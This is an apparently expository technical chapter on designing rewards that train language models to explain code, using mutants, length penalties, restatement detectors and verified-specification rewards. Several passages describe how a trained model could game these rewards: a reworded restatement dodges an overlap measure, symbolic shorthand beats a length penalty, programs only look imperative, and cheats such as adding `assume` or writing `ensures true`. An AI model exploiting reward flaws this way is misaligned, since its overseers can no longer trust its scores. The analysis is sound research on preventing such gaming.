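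Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, shortened job descriptions at LinkedIn. The reader was a small ranking model that estimates the probability that a job matches a search. The reward was

$$R = -\text{KL}(p_{\text{sum}}\,\|\,p_{\text{raw}}) - w\left(\frac{\text{len}_{\text{sum}}}{\text{len}_{\text{raw}}}\right)^2.$$

The first term measures how far the ranking model's probabilities move when it is given the summary instead of the full description. The second term, with weight $w$, penalizes the summary's length relative to the source's. Because this ratio is squared, the penalty grows faster than the summary's length.

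Behdin and colleagues compared this penalty with one that didn't apply to descriptions under 256 tokens or to summaries no longer than a third of the original. The table shows some of their results. Ranking quality is NDCG@10, which measures how well the system orders the top ten jobs, and each change is relative to using full descriptions.

| Training method | Length penalty | Weight $w$ | Reduction in length | Change in ranking quality |
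|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to summarise | None | – | 52% | -2.5% |
| Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO) | None | 0 | 66% | -1.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | With free allowance | 0.1 | 84% | -1.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | With free allowance | 1 | 92% | -2.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | On every summary | 1 | 95% | -2.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | On every summary | 10 | 98% | -3.9% |
| GSPO (a related method) | On every summary | 0.4 | 93% | -2.0% |

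Behdin and colleagues chose the GSPO run in the last row. Quality almost always dropped steeply when length was reduced by more than 93% to 95%. They believe the summariser had to discard information at this point because ordinary language couldn't express it any more briefly. The summaries were mostly well-formed text, and a terse note-taking style appeared only at high penalty weights.

In the run without a length penalty, the summaries became shorter than those from the prompt alone, and the ranking improved. The reward depended only on whether the ranking model reached the same verdict, so details that didn't affect the verdict earned nothing. *SumOne* rewards recovering the text itself, which gives every detail some value. The discrimination score has the same weakness whenever the examiner includes equivalent mutants. A length penalty then has to counteract the main reward instead of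 only removing details that earn nothing.

Summaries could be up to a third of the original length without penalty, but when the penalty had a high weight, the model unexpectedly made them far shorter. Behdin and colleagues attribute this to a safety margin, since going over the limit reduced the reward much more than staying well below it. A model that explains code might likewise leave out edge cases that would have fit within the limit.

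### Short restatements

A cap or penalty based on word count can't distinguish a restatement of a one-line function from an explanation of the same length. For `return c * 9 / 5 + 32;`, "Multiplies c by 9/5 and adds 32" restates the line, and "Converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit" gives its purpose. Both have seven words, and both rule out any mutant that alters the result. "Returns the average" does score higher under a length penalty than the student's literal translation of `sum(lst)/len(lst)`, but only because English has a short word for that calculation.

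A model can also shorten a restatement by packing it into symbols. Here is one for the last-zero function:

`x=-1; i=0; while i<length: if values[i]=0, x=i; i++; return x`

This shorthand has ten words when split on spaces, and a listener that reads code can use it to reject all seven mutants. Its reward is $1 - 10\lambda$, which is higher than the relational explanation's $6/7 - 16\lambda$ at every $\lambda$. Counting characters instead of words doesn't help, because the shorthand is still shorter, with 61 characters to the relational explanation's 72. Allamanis and colleagues' 128-character cap would allow both.

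Language models can write and read text that is much further from ordinary prose. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) prompted models to compress documents without keeping them readable for people. The compressed texts mixed abbreviations, symbols, emojis and words from several languages. In the most striking case, the text shrank to 27.9% of its original length and kept 99.5% of its meaning by their measure. University students answered questions about ten compressed texts less accurately than about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

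Models differed in how well they could read each other's shorthand. On one set of questions, a DeepSeek model kept about 96% of its usual accuracy with texts compressed by GPT-5.4, but only 74% with texts compressed by Kimi. Some shorthand might therefore earn less reward if the listener comes from a different model family than the writer. But the 96% result shows that this isn't reliable protection, and shorthand based on the code's notation would be easier for most models to read.

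Compression tends to lose fine details, which are what mutants change. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrote documents with about 40 logical symbols and cut their length by 41.5% on average. GPT-4.1 still answered 99.1% of questions about the main facts correctly, but on questions designed to test small details, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.3%. One rewrite shortened a deadline of 30 calendar days to "30D", which could also mean 30 business days. A writer explaining code can largely avoid such losses by copying the compact symbols that the source already uses for its details, such as `<`.

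These models used shorthand because a prompt told them to. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested whether a length penalty alone would change how a model writes. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to turn structured event records into English sentences. Most of the sentences had two correct versions, one shorter than the other, for example because it left out an optional "that".

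When nothing held the model close to its original way of writing, every run with a length penalty ended with an almost exclusive preference for leaving out an optional "that". Runs without a penalty had no consistent preference. The preference carried over to phrases that weren't part of this training, such as "sure (that)". People use both versions and tend to keep the "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so the model had learned to drop a word that can help a reader. This change is much smaller than a switch to symbols, but the reward produced it without any instruction to be terse.

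Clark and colleagues also trained the model with a penalty for drifting from its original choice of words. The preference for shorter versions still grew, but more gradually. A similar penalty could discourage a model from writing explanations in coded shorthand. It would do little to prevent restatements of the code in ordinary English, which a model may already produce by default.

Removing words also doesn't save a reader a proportional amount of work. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with versions by language models and found that larger cuts in word count went with larger increases in predicted reading time per word (a correlation of -0.458). A shorter text may still take less time to read overall, but a reward that subtracts the same amount for every word penalizes an easy "the" as much as a dense symbol that is harder to read.

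## Measuring and penalising a lack of abstraction

Length is only an indirect sign that an explanation restates the code. An examiner could instead look for restatement itself and subtract points for it. Possible signs are that the explanation uses the same words as the code, divides into pieces that match single lines, fails a grader's rubric, or doesn't resemble explanations that people consider good. All of these can identify the 29-word restatement of the last-zero function, but a writer can often remove the sign without making the explanation any more abstract.

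### Words shared with the code

Style guides warn programmers against comments that restate the code. *Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments* (2018) quotes Google's advice to "avoid comments that just repeat what the code does" and cites another guide that tells programmers to explain their aim at a higher level of abstraction than the code. The paper still found that comments that repeat the code are prevalent in popular open-source Java projects. Language models train on public code, so they have probably seen many restatements.

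The simplest way to detect a restatement is to count how many of its words also occur in the code. In this table, "Returns" counts as a match for `return`:

| Explanation | Words that occur in the code | Words that contain a variable name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 | 7/7 |
| Relational | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 6/7 |
| Vague | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1/7 |
| Reworded restatement | 0 of 35 | 0 of 35 | 7/7 |

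The vague explanation has a match only because the word "for" is also a keyword in C. Counting only variable names avoids such accidental matches and separates the first two rows more clearly.

The last row shows how to evade both counts. It describes this text:

"Sets the result to minus one, counts up through the positions from zero while they are below the array's size, sets the result to the current position whenever the element there is zero, and returns the result."

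This still follows the loop step by step, and a literal listener can use it to reject all seven mutants. It is six words longer than the original restatement, which adds only 0.03 to the length penalty at 0.005 per word. The examiner could add synonyms to the list, so that "zero" matches `0` and "array" matches `values`, but this would also raise the relational explanation's overlap, because it contains both words.

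*Deep Learning to Detect Redundant Method Comments* notes that the advice against repetition may seem contradictory, since a comment that explains code presumably has to repeat some of it. The sentence "each later zero overwrites `x`" helps a developer who has to change the function, but it can hardly avoid naming `x`. A penalty on shared words would discourage this sentence more than it would discourage a restatement in different words.

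### Segments that match single lines

A restatement usually follows the order of the code, whatever words it uses. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (Smith, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) uses this to tell multistructural answers from relational ones, a distinction that the unit tests in Smith and Zilles' grading method can't make.

They gave GPT-4o the code and asked it to match each segment of a student's explanation with the lines it described, using only the student's own words. GPT-4o could match one segment to several lines and leave parts of the explanation or the code unmatched. The prompt included two worked examples about a function that adds up positive numbers. In one, a line-by-line answer became six segments, including one for the line that defines the function. In the other, a relational answer was a single segment covering the whole function.

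To test the method, two researchers labelled 200 answers to each of the eight Auckland exercises as multistructural and correct, relational and correct, or incorrect. Their kappas were 0.80 and 0.83 on the two exercises they both labelled.

Smith and colleagues classified an answer as multistructural if it had more segments than a set threshold, and as relational otherwise. They tried thresholds from 1 to 4. They expected 1 to work best, but it agreed with the human labels on only 68% of answers, with a kappa of 0.30. A threshold of 2 raised agreement to 81% and kappa to 0.61.

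The reason was that GPT-4o often put phrases such as "defines a function foo that takes..." in a separate segment. The course had told students to include these details, so they appeared in relational answers too. When Smith and colleagues dropped segments that matched only the function's definition, a threshold of 1 also reached 81% and 0.61. The change made the rule easier to justify but did not improve the best result.

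With that kappa, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so the segment count is clearly informative. But the number of segments varied so much within each group that the two groups overlapped widely, which limits how well any threshold can separate them. Smith and colleagues proposed giving students the count as feedback, perhaps as a bar showing how far their answer is from a single segment. They had not yet checked whether people would divide the answers as GPT-4o did.

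One of their examples is similar to the last-zero function but returns the index of the first zero, or -1 if there is none. They expected a complete relational answer to produce three segments: the definition, the general behaviour and the -1. They suggested ignoring the segment about the -1 as well, so that students don't lose marks for being thorough. A teacher can make such exceptions for eight exercises, but someone training a model on thousands of functions would need a general rule.

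Without that exception, a segment penalty creates a similar problem to a length penalty. Suppose each segment after the first costs $\nu$, so that an explanation with $s$ segments earns $D(E) - \nu(s-1)$. The segment counts below are estimates of how GPT-4o would divide each text:

| Explanation of the last-zero function | Segments | Score | $\nu = 0.1$ | $\nu = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of the last zero | 1 | 5/7 | 0.71 | **0.71** |
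| The same, with the -1 | 2 | 6/7 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the -1 and the loop condition | 3 | 7/7 | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Restatement | 5 | 7/7 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The penalty does stop the full restatement from scoring highest. But no value of $\nu$ makes the second row alone score highest, although it is the explanation a caller needs. The -1 and the loop condition each add one segment and rule out one mutant, so including either changes the reward by the same amount. The writer therefore scores best by including both when $\nu$ is below $1/7$ and neither when it is above $1/7$.

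The reworded restatement could also evade this measure. It is one long sentence about what the function returns, so GPT-4o might match all of it to the whole function. GPT-4o might instead split it at "starting at minus one", but a model in training would try many phrasings, and the reward would favour those that GPT-4o didn't split. The error rate, which was 19% on students' answers, could therefore be much higher on answers from a model that learns where the errors are.

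### Rules about form in formal specifications

Researchers in formal verification have tried to prevent restatement with a stricter rule. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) turns 161 HumanEval problems into specifications in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification. If the specification already contains a way to calculate the answer, the model can copy that method, and the proof becomes trivial.

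Thakur and colleagues therefore wrote every specification in non-computable form, as a logical statement that Lean can't simply run. In one example, the program must check whether a list is a palindrome with a sum of at most $w$. The computable version says that the result is true exactly when both conditions hold. The non-computable version consists of four implications, such as "if the list is not a palindrome, the result is not true". It is also weaker, because a program that always returns false would satisfy all four. GPT-4o wrote a program from each version, but its short proof worked only for the computable one. The non-computable version made the proof harder but still stated both conditions openly.

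In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) replaced a recursive formula for Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two, with an inductive relation. The relation states that number 0 is 0, number 1 is 1, and if number $n$ is $f_1$ and number $n+1$ is $f_2$, then number $n+2$ is $f_1 + f_2$. Lean can't run this as a function, but they point out that the recursive function is easy to recover from it. The relation has the same two starting values and the same addition as the program.

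A writer can satisfy a rule about a specification's form without abstracting anything. For the last-zero function, an abstract specification could say, without mentioning a loop, that either the result is -1 and no element is zero, or the element at the resulting index is zero and no later element is. An inductive relation could instead say that the answer before any elements is -1, and that if the answer after $k$ elements is $a$, the answer after $k+1$ elements is $k$ if `values[k]` is 0 and $a$ otherwise. Both specifications can be non-computable, but the second restates the loop.

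A specification can also restate the code with very little disguise. For the problem of adding two integers, Thakur and colleagues specified that the result minus $x$ minus $y$ must be 0. This avoids the plus sign, but moving two terms across the equation brings it back. This was the only problem that any of the models they tested solved from start to finish. They left out the MD5 checksum, a fixed sequence of operations for producing a short fingerprint of a file, partly because its specification has to describe the exact computation. No specification of such code could satisfy a rule that always required abstraction.

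### Graders with a rubric

Gloeckle and colleagues allowed specifications that give away the answer, but changed what the model had to produce. Their specifications describe results by composing functions, while the programs must be imperative, updating variables step by step as the C example does, so copying the specification doesn't solve the task. But in Lean, the models could still wrap a copied calculation in a program that only looked imperative, so the researchers added detailed rules to the prompt and used a language model to judge whether each program obeyed them.

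On Verina, another set of verified programming problems, GPT-5's success rate was 75.1% without this check and 51.9% with it. Gloeckle and colleagues reviewed the remaining programs by hand and found them properly imperative. The judge therefore seems to have rejected programs that a purely formal check would have accepted. Still, in their review of the system's attempts, they mention an agent that used the library function `Array.push` where the task required moving elements within the array.

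A language model could judge explanations of code in the same way. The examiner would write a rubric, and the grader would decide whether each criterion applies after reading the code and the explanation. Unlike a word count, the grader can recognise that "switching to the current position" means `x = i`. However, a rubric for abstraction is harder to write than one for imperative code. Gloeckle and colleagues could require that the important steps use only constant-time operations, but no similar test defines how much detail an explanation should contain.

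Some evidence suggests that a model's ratings of explanations agree with people's. *LEDEX* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models to explain why a program is wrong and then fix it. GPT-4 and human developers rated explanations for 50 faulty programs from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a correct explanation with a detailed hint for fixing the code. Both ranked four systems in the same order, although GPT-4's averages were 0.17 to 0.42 points higher. However, the rubric rewarded correctness and helpfulness rather than abstraction. The models also weren't trained on GPT-4's ratings, and the agreement might not hold if they were.

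Hybrid answers, which begin with a one-line summary and continue with a full restatement, are a difficult case for any rubric. Denny and colleagues counted such answers from students as relational, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether the student understands the code. A hybrid is also better for a developer than a restatement alone, because the developer can read the first sentence and skip the rest.

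In training, however, the summary may add nothing to the score. An explanation that opens with "Searches the array for zeros" and then restates the code rejects all seven mutants, but the restatement alone would do the same. A rubric that only requires a stated purpose might accept this vague opening. Forbidding any description of individual lines would rule out the restatement, but also the useful sentence about overwriting `x`.

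The examiner could give the listener only the first sentence. The vague opening would then score 1/7 and the relational one 6/7. But the reworded restatement is also a single sentence, and it would score 7/7.

A better criterion might be whether each sentence gives information that no single line of the code contains. The restated sentences in a hybrid would fail, and "each later zero overwrites `x`" would pass. The grader would still have to notice that the reworded restatement only joins several lines, which requires the same judgement about abstraction that the rubric was supposed to replace.

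### Similarity to reference explanations

Instead of describing a good explanation, the examiner can collect examples and reward similarity to them. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 for their explanations of faulty programs. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each explanation into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If $G$ is the set of reference explanations for a faulty program, the similarity and reward for an explanation $e$ are

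$$S(e) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(\text{emb}(e), \text{emb}(g)\big), \qquad R(e) = \frac{50\,S(e) - 35}{3}.$$

A similarity of 0.7 gave a reward of 0, and the usual range of 0.4 to 1 mapped to rewards between -5 and 5. A separate reward measured the quality of the fix.

In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the reference explanations. It wrote each one together with a fix, and Jiang and colleagues kept the explanation if the fix passed every test. This filter checks the fix rather than the style of the explanation, so a line-by-line account could become a reference. After training with both rewards, one model's average rating from developers rose from 2.60 to 2.76. The increase is small, and because both rewards changed at once, the contribution of similarity can't be isolated from this result.

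For the last-zero function, a relational reference would make the restatement look unusual. But it might not expose a wrong explanation such as "Returns the index of the first zero in the array, or -1 if there is none", which describes the mutant with the early `break`. That sentence differs from the correct explanation by one word, so its embedding would probably be very similar. A similarity measure therefore needs a separate test of accuracy alongside it, such as the mutants or the round trip.

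Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, used one small network to explain a certificate in English and a second network to rebuild the certificate from the explanation. A certificate is a machine-checkable record of why a system does or doesn't have some property. It might list the states on a path to a particular outcome. A program compared the facts in the original and rebuilt certificates. Training rewarded both a match between those facts and closeness to a reference explanation.

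Rodriguez and colleagues wanted the first network to learn from the references what to emphasise and how much to include. For example, an explanation of a path can omit some intermediate states. But if a proof depends on a set of states that the system can never leave, omitting one of them may invalidate it. They therefore required every certificate to be accurate but treated completeness as an editorial choice.

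The references came from 48 templates that domain experts wrote, four for each of 12 categories of certificate, rather than from freely written explanations. The templates also left out little. One example explanation lists every state on a seven-state path. With the best single setting, the explanations preserved 94% of the facts on average. The network had learned the experts' phrasing and level of detail, but this is weak evidence that references can teach a model to leave things out. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the workflows' owners found the explanations comprehensible, but leave a formal study with human readers to future work.

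Their results also show that similarity to a reference is a poor measure of accuracy. They compared the generated explanations with the references using BERTScore, which measures similarity between the embeddings of individual words. Explanations that passed the round trip without a false fact averaged 0.95, and those that failed averaged 0.88. Most of the failures involved a single wrong fact, such as a state in the wrong role, which leaves nearly all the other words unchanged.

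The references did keep the two networks compatible. When Rodriguez and colleagues removed the reward for matching the references and relied on the round trip and a fluency score, the first network's output drifted until the second could no longer use it, and the round trip collapsed within one or two passes through the training data. They had to keep at least a tenth of the original weight on the references.

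They also checked whether the networks had developed a private code. With the text unchanged, 61.7% of the explanations passed the round trip. Shuffling the words lowered this to 6.2%, and swapping two state names to 17.1%, so the second network's output depended on state names and word order. A restatement would pass this check too, because its meaning also depends on them.

Rodriguez and colleagues compared their system with four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which received a few examples in the prompt but no training. All four explained a certificate by listing its contents. The best pair of models passed the round trip on 76.1% of certificates, compared with 90.0% for the trained system when it could choose among 37 settings. Listing the contents did not always work, because the models misspelled names, left out states and assigned states to the wrong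 roles. Still, the results show that fairly recent models can simply restate structured material when asked to explain it, even before any reward encourages them to.

For code, the examiner would need references that leave out the loop condition and similar details. The discrimination score would still reward the writer for putting those details back whenever a mutant changes them, so the similarity reward would have to outweigh that gain. A similarity reward that strong could also discourage the writer from mentioning an unusual edge case that is missing from the references.

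## Scoring only with mutants that change behaviour

The examiner could stop awarding points for details like the loop condition rather than try to outweigh those points. The restatement of the last-zero function scores higher than the relational explanation only because a literal listener rejects the equivalent mutant with `i != length`. If the examiner drops equivalent mutants before scoring, details that don't affect the function's behaviour earn no points, and both score 6/6.

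A tie gives a model no reason to prefer the relational explanation, but now even a small length penalty does. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per word, the restatement scores $1 - 29\lambda$ and the relational explanation scores $1 - 16\lambda$. The relational explanation therefore scores higher at every positive $\lambda$, and it stays the best choice until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.028, when dropping "or -1 if there is none" starts to increase the reward. With the equivalent mutant included, the usable range of $\lambda$ was only 0.020 to 0.024.

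A tiny length penalty could be enough in principle, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Two restatements and two relational explanations get advantages of -1 and +1 whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 0.0001. But the penalty also has to outweigh the listener's mistakes. Suppose the listener wrongly accepts 3% more of the mutants after a relational explanation, which is harder to check against code. Before the penalty, the restatement then scores 0.03 higher on average, and its 13 extra words cancel that lead only if $\lambda$ is above 0.0023.

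Filtering also does nothing about the ten-word restatement in symbols, which scores 6/6 too and still benefits from any length penalty.

### Finding the equivalent mutants

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives an idea of how common equivalent mutants are. The paper's tool alters programs in the verification language Dafny and checks whether each mutant still satisfies the program's formal specification. It made 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. The researchers checked 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files by hand. Of these, 157 (55%) were equivalent to the original, 77 pointed to gaps in the specification, and 50 remained unclear.

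The 55% is a share of the survivors, so the share among all mutants is probably much lower. But a specification loses points only for survivors, so more than half of the points lost in this sample were for mutants that the specification did not need to reject. The check took one person eight hours, or about 1.7 minutes per mutant, which is too slow for training on thousands of functions.

No program can fully replace that person. For any program $Q$, we can write a function $h(n)$ that runs $Q$ for $n$ steps and returns 1 if $Q$ finishes in that time and 0 otherwise. Suppose a function returns `0 * h(n)` and a mutant returns `1 * h(n)`. The original always returns 0, so the mutant is equivalent exactly when $Q$ never finishes. A procedure that recognised every equivalent mutant could therefore tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

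Many individual cases are still easy, and an examiner can avoid some of them by choosing the mutation operators well. Amaral and colleagues found 97 operators in tools for other languages that could be applied to Dafny, and dropped seven because they always produced equivalent mutants. One of the seven makes a field static, meaning all objects of a class share it. In Dafny only constants can be static, so the change has no effect. For other mutants, the examiner can use tests, a search for new inputs, or a proof to check whether behaviour changes.

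The easiest filter to apply keeps a mutant only if it fails an existing test. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) uses this rule in a benchmark of 420 Python and Java methods, for which models write postconditions, or formal statements of what must hold after a method finishes. Every mutant the filter keeps behaves differently from the original code, but the filter may also discard mutants that differ only on inputs the tests don't cover.

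Suppose the only test for the last-zero function is the array [5, 0]. Only three mutants fail it: the one with `!=`, the one that stops an element early and the one that sets `x` to `i+1`. If scoring uses only those three, "Returns the index of a zero, if there is one" scores 3/3, although it doesn't say that the function picks the last zero or returns -1 when there is none. This can happen even though the test runs every line of the function. The methods in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark have an average line coverage of 99%, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

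A search can find inputs that the existing tests lack. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find specifications that allow more than one result for the same input. The tool translates the original method into Python and generates inputs, aiming for 200 that satisfy the method's precondition (the formal statement of which inputs it accepts). It then makes mutants, keeps those that Dafny can still verify against the specification, and runs them on the same inputs. If a mutant returns something different from the original, the tool records the input and has Dafny confirm the result.

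In one example, a method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large. The specification requires only a non-negative answer, so a mutant that always returns 0 also satisfies it. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original returns 462, so the mutant isn't equivalent to the original.

Random inputs rarely satisfy a strict precondition, such as a requirement that the rungs' heights be positive and strictly increasing. The tool therefore detects common preconditions and builds inputs that satisfy them. This raised the share of methods with at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

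Such guidance wouldn't help much with the last-zero function, because its contract contains nothing about zeros. Suppose a search draws 200 arrays of ten integers, each chosen uniformly from -1000 to 1000. Only an array with at least two zeros exposes the mutant that stops at the first zero, and the chance that at least one of the 200 arrays does is about 0.2%. The filter would almost certainly discard this mutant as equivalent, and including the word "last" in an explanation would no longer raise its score. If the integers come from 0 to 2 instead, about 90% of the arrays expose the mutant. The search therefore needs to include values that appear in the code's conditions.

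A failed search doesn't prove that a mutant is equivalent. Silva and colleagues' tool produced a mutation score but no proof for 324 methods. Of these, 72 had an exact specification, which allows a single result for each input. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of those 72 below 100%. The relational explanation of the last-zero function has the same problem when it scores 6/7.

An exact specification, which allows only one result for each input, can also settle whether a mutant is equivalent, because any mutant that satisfies it must return what the original returns. Silva and colleagues' tool checks that a specification is exact by calling the method twice with the same input and using Dafny to prove, from the specification alone, that the results are equal. A specification of the last-zero function can be exact without mentioning a loop. If a verifier proves that the `i != length` mutant satisfies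 such a specification, the mutant is equivalent.

If a verifier finds no proof, the mutant may still behave the same as the original code. Exact specifications are also scarce. Only 587 of the 3,910 methods in Silva and colleagues' data had one, and most ordinary code has no formal specification.

An examiner only has to filter the mutants once, before training, so the computing time is manageable. The tool used 58 hours of processor time for all 3,910 methods, much of it verifying mutants, which a score for prose doesn't require.

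### Which changes in behaviour count

Whether a mutant is equivalent depends on what the examiner counts as behaviour. If a caller passes a length of -1 to the last-zero function, the original skips the loop and returns -1, but the mutant with `i != length` enters the loop and reads outside the array. The mutant is equivalent only because the contract rules out negative lengths.

Most functions have no written contract, so the examiner has to decide which inputs to permit. An examiner who permits too many inputs rewards the writer for describing accidental behaviour, such as what the function does with a negative length, while one who permits too few lets the writer leave out cases that callers will meet, such as an empty array.

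The examiner also has to decide which effects count. Silva and colleagues compare the values a method returns and any stored data it is allowed to modify, but not running time or printed text. By this standard, a version of the last-zero function that searches backwards is equivalent to the original, although it may stop after one element where the original reads a million. Someone trying to speed up a slow program would care about that difference. Deleting a line that writes to a log changes nothing for the caller, but an administrator may rely on the log.

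An examiner can time the programs and compare their logs. But if every log message and difference in speed counts as behaviour, a relational explanation needs many more details to score full marks, while a restatement already includes most of them. A broad definition of behaviour therefore restores some of the advantage that restatements lost to the filter.

Mutants that crash need a separate rule. Zhang and Zhai removed mutants that throw exceptions in normal use, because a postcondition only applies once a method has finished. Mutants that always crash are also too easy for a listener to reject using a prose explanation, since any text that begins with "Returns" implies that the code doesn't always crash.

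A crash on one kind of input can be informative, though. Suppose a function returns the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty. A mutant that deletes the check for an empty list will divide by zero when given one. The explanation "Returns the average of the list" doesn't clearly rule out this crash, but adding "or 0 if the list is empty" does. A sensible rule would keep mutants that crash on some permitted inputs and drop those that crash on all of them.

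### Mutants that resemble real mistakes

After filtering, each remaining mutant counts equally, so the choice of mutants determines how much each part of the behaviour affects the score. Zhang and Zhai use mutants as stand-ins for realistic bugs. Besides making the usual small changes, they had GPT-4o-mini replace conditions, loop headers and method calls with faulty versions. They describe their measure as a proxy for how much behaviour a set of postconditions covers, not a definitive test of completeness.

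GPT-5's postconditions rejected every mutant in 25.5% of attempts with the full set, and in 26.2% with only 80% of the mutants. The result therefore doesn't depend on a few unusual mutants, but this stability doesn't show that the mutants resemble the mistakes programmers make.

The test was hard to pass even without equivalent mutants. GPT-5's postconditions held in every test of the original code in 48.3% of attempts, and slightly more than half of those attempts also rejected every mutant. Claude Sonnet 4.5's postconditions held in 62.9% of attempts and also rejected every mutant in 20.7%. Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions from these two models missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the returned value too loosely, for example by specifying only its type or a rough range.

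People overlook such gaps too. In one of the collections that Silva and colleagues checked, 51 specifications allowed more than one result, and human graders had approved 19 of them as complete. Mutants that change behaviour can therefore expose omissions that a grader with a rubric might miss.

To make their mutants more realistic, Amaral and colleagues read 1,475 code changes that looked like bug fixes and derived ten new mutation operators from them, including one that swaps two neighbouring statements. Specifications failed to reject 31.5% of the mutants from the new operators and 24.4% of those from the established ones. Some of this difference may come from equivalent mutants, since swapping two independent statements often doesn't change the program's behaviour.

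Another way to imitate a programmer's misunderstanding is to alter a program's description and write new code from the altered version. Hamidi, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) did this for 29 short exercises in *Intent-Based Mutation Testing*. They hid one word of the description at a time and had BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, suggest a replacement. GPT-3.5 then wrote a Java program from each altered description. In one exercise, "even" became "odd", so the new program sorted the values at the odd positions of a list.

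The same method could turn "last zero" into "first zero" in a description of the example function. Such mutants test whether an explanation states the purpose correctly, as a relational explanation should. They still need filtering, because some altered descriptions produce programs that behave like the original. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many do. By one count, 71% of the programs that compiled behaved differently from the original, while the average test results suggest that about a third did.

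However, altering the description doesn't put restatements at a disadvantage. The new programs differed from the originals by about 69 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for mutants that replace single tokens. A literal listener with a restatement can reject such a program at the first line that doesn't match.

Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, made mutants without needing an existing description. They asked GPT-4o-mini to describe a method, then rewrite it from that description. This round trip often introduces errors, which serve as the mutations. In their example, the original method adds a space to a comment unless the comment begins with one of a few listed characters. The description didn't say which punctuation marks these were, so the rewritten method checked for different ones.

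These mutants are especially good at exposing gaps in the explanation that produced them. Suppose a writer explains the last-zero function as "Returns the index of a zero in the array, or -1 if there is none", and a model uses this to write a program that stops at the first zero. The program returns a different result from the original function for [0, 0], but it fits the explanation, so a careful listener accepts it and the writer loses points. Changing "a zero" to "the last zero" fixes the problem without restating any code.

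The study also compared broad descriptions, which focused on a method's purpose, with precise ones, which focused on implementation details. From each kind of description, the model wrote ten programs for each of 40 methods from real projects. Tests could not distinguish the rebuilt program from the original in 1 of 400 cases with broad descriptions and 8 of 400 with precise ones. Both rates are low, partly because code from real projects often depends on other code that the model may not know about. But precise descriptions would have earned a round-trip reward slightly more often than broad ones.

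All 40 methods contained a real bug, so Hamidi and colleagues could also test how well the mutants represented real mistakes. They simulated a developer who chooses tests to detect the mutants, and counted how many of the bugs those tests revealed. Four tests chosen using round-trip mutants revealed about 4.3 times as many bugs as four chosen using traditional mutants. But with more tests, the round-trip approach levelled off at about 45% of the bugs, while the traditional approach reached about 75% after some 60 tests. An examiner who wants the score to reflect real mistakes would probably do best to use both kinds of mutant.

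### Wrong outputs instead of altered code

Another way to avoid equivalent mutants is to alter the program's outputs instead of its code. Huang and colleagues did this in SpecRL, the trained system most similar to a model rewarded for explaining code. A language model suggested inputs, each program ran on them, and the language model then proposed wrong results. The programs always return the same result for the same input, so an altered result can never be correct.

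For the last-zero function, a test of this kind might pair the array [0, 0] with the wrong result 0. A specification has to include "last" in some form to reject this pair. But replacing `i < length` with `i != length` doesn't produce a wrong result, so mentioning the loop condition doesn't increase the reward.

The reward has four stages, and scoring stops as soon as a specification fails one:

| Stage | Reward |
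|---|---|
| The model's output contains a usable Dafny file | 0.05 |
| The file compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects wrong results | 0.50 × share rejected |

A verified specification that rejects six wrong results out of ten therefore earns 0.80. Huang and colleagues added two safeguards against cheating. A model gets 0 if it changes the program or adds an `assume` statement, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. It also gets 0 for an empty specification such as `ensures true`, which would otherwise earn 0.50 because it always verifies. That would be more than the 0.20 for a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify.

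They trained the models on 4,389 programs and tested them on 232 longer ones from a different source. With the 7-billion-parameter model, Dafny could verify 10.40% of the specifications, a 91% relative increase over supervised training alone. The average share of wrong results rejected rose from 18.15% to 24.30%. GPT-5.1, which had none of this training, reached 11.10% and 19.60% on these measures.

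These averages must include specifications that failed verification. If they counted only verified specifications, the share of wrong results rejected could not exceed 10.40%. Much of the 24.30% therefore comes from specifications that Dafny could not prove the program satisfies.

Huang and colleagues also tried a reward that gave full marks to any specification provably at least as strong as a reference. Specifications from the model trained with this reward rejected 17.58% of wrong results, slightly fewer than the supervised model's, because a specification could earn full marks by matching a weak reference. For example, one method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true if it finds one. Its reference specification said only that a result of true means such an item exists, which rejects two of eight wrong results.

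The model trained against references added that the result must be true if the first item has the name. This rejects five of the eight, but the model could earn no more reward because its answer was already stronger than the reference. SpecRL kept rewarding improvements until its model stated that the result is true exactly when some item has the name, which rejects all eight.

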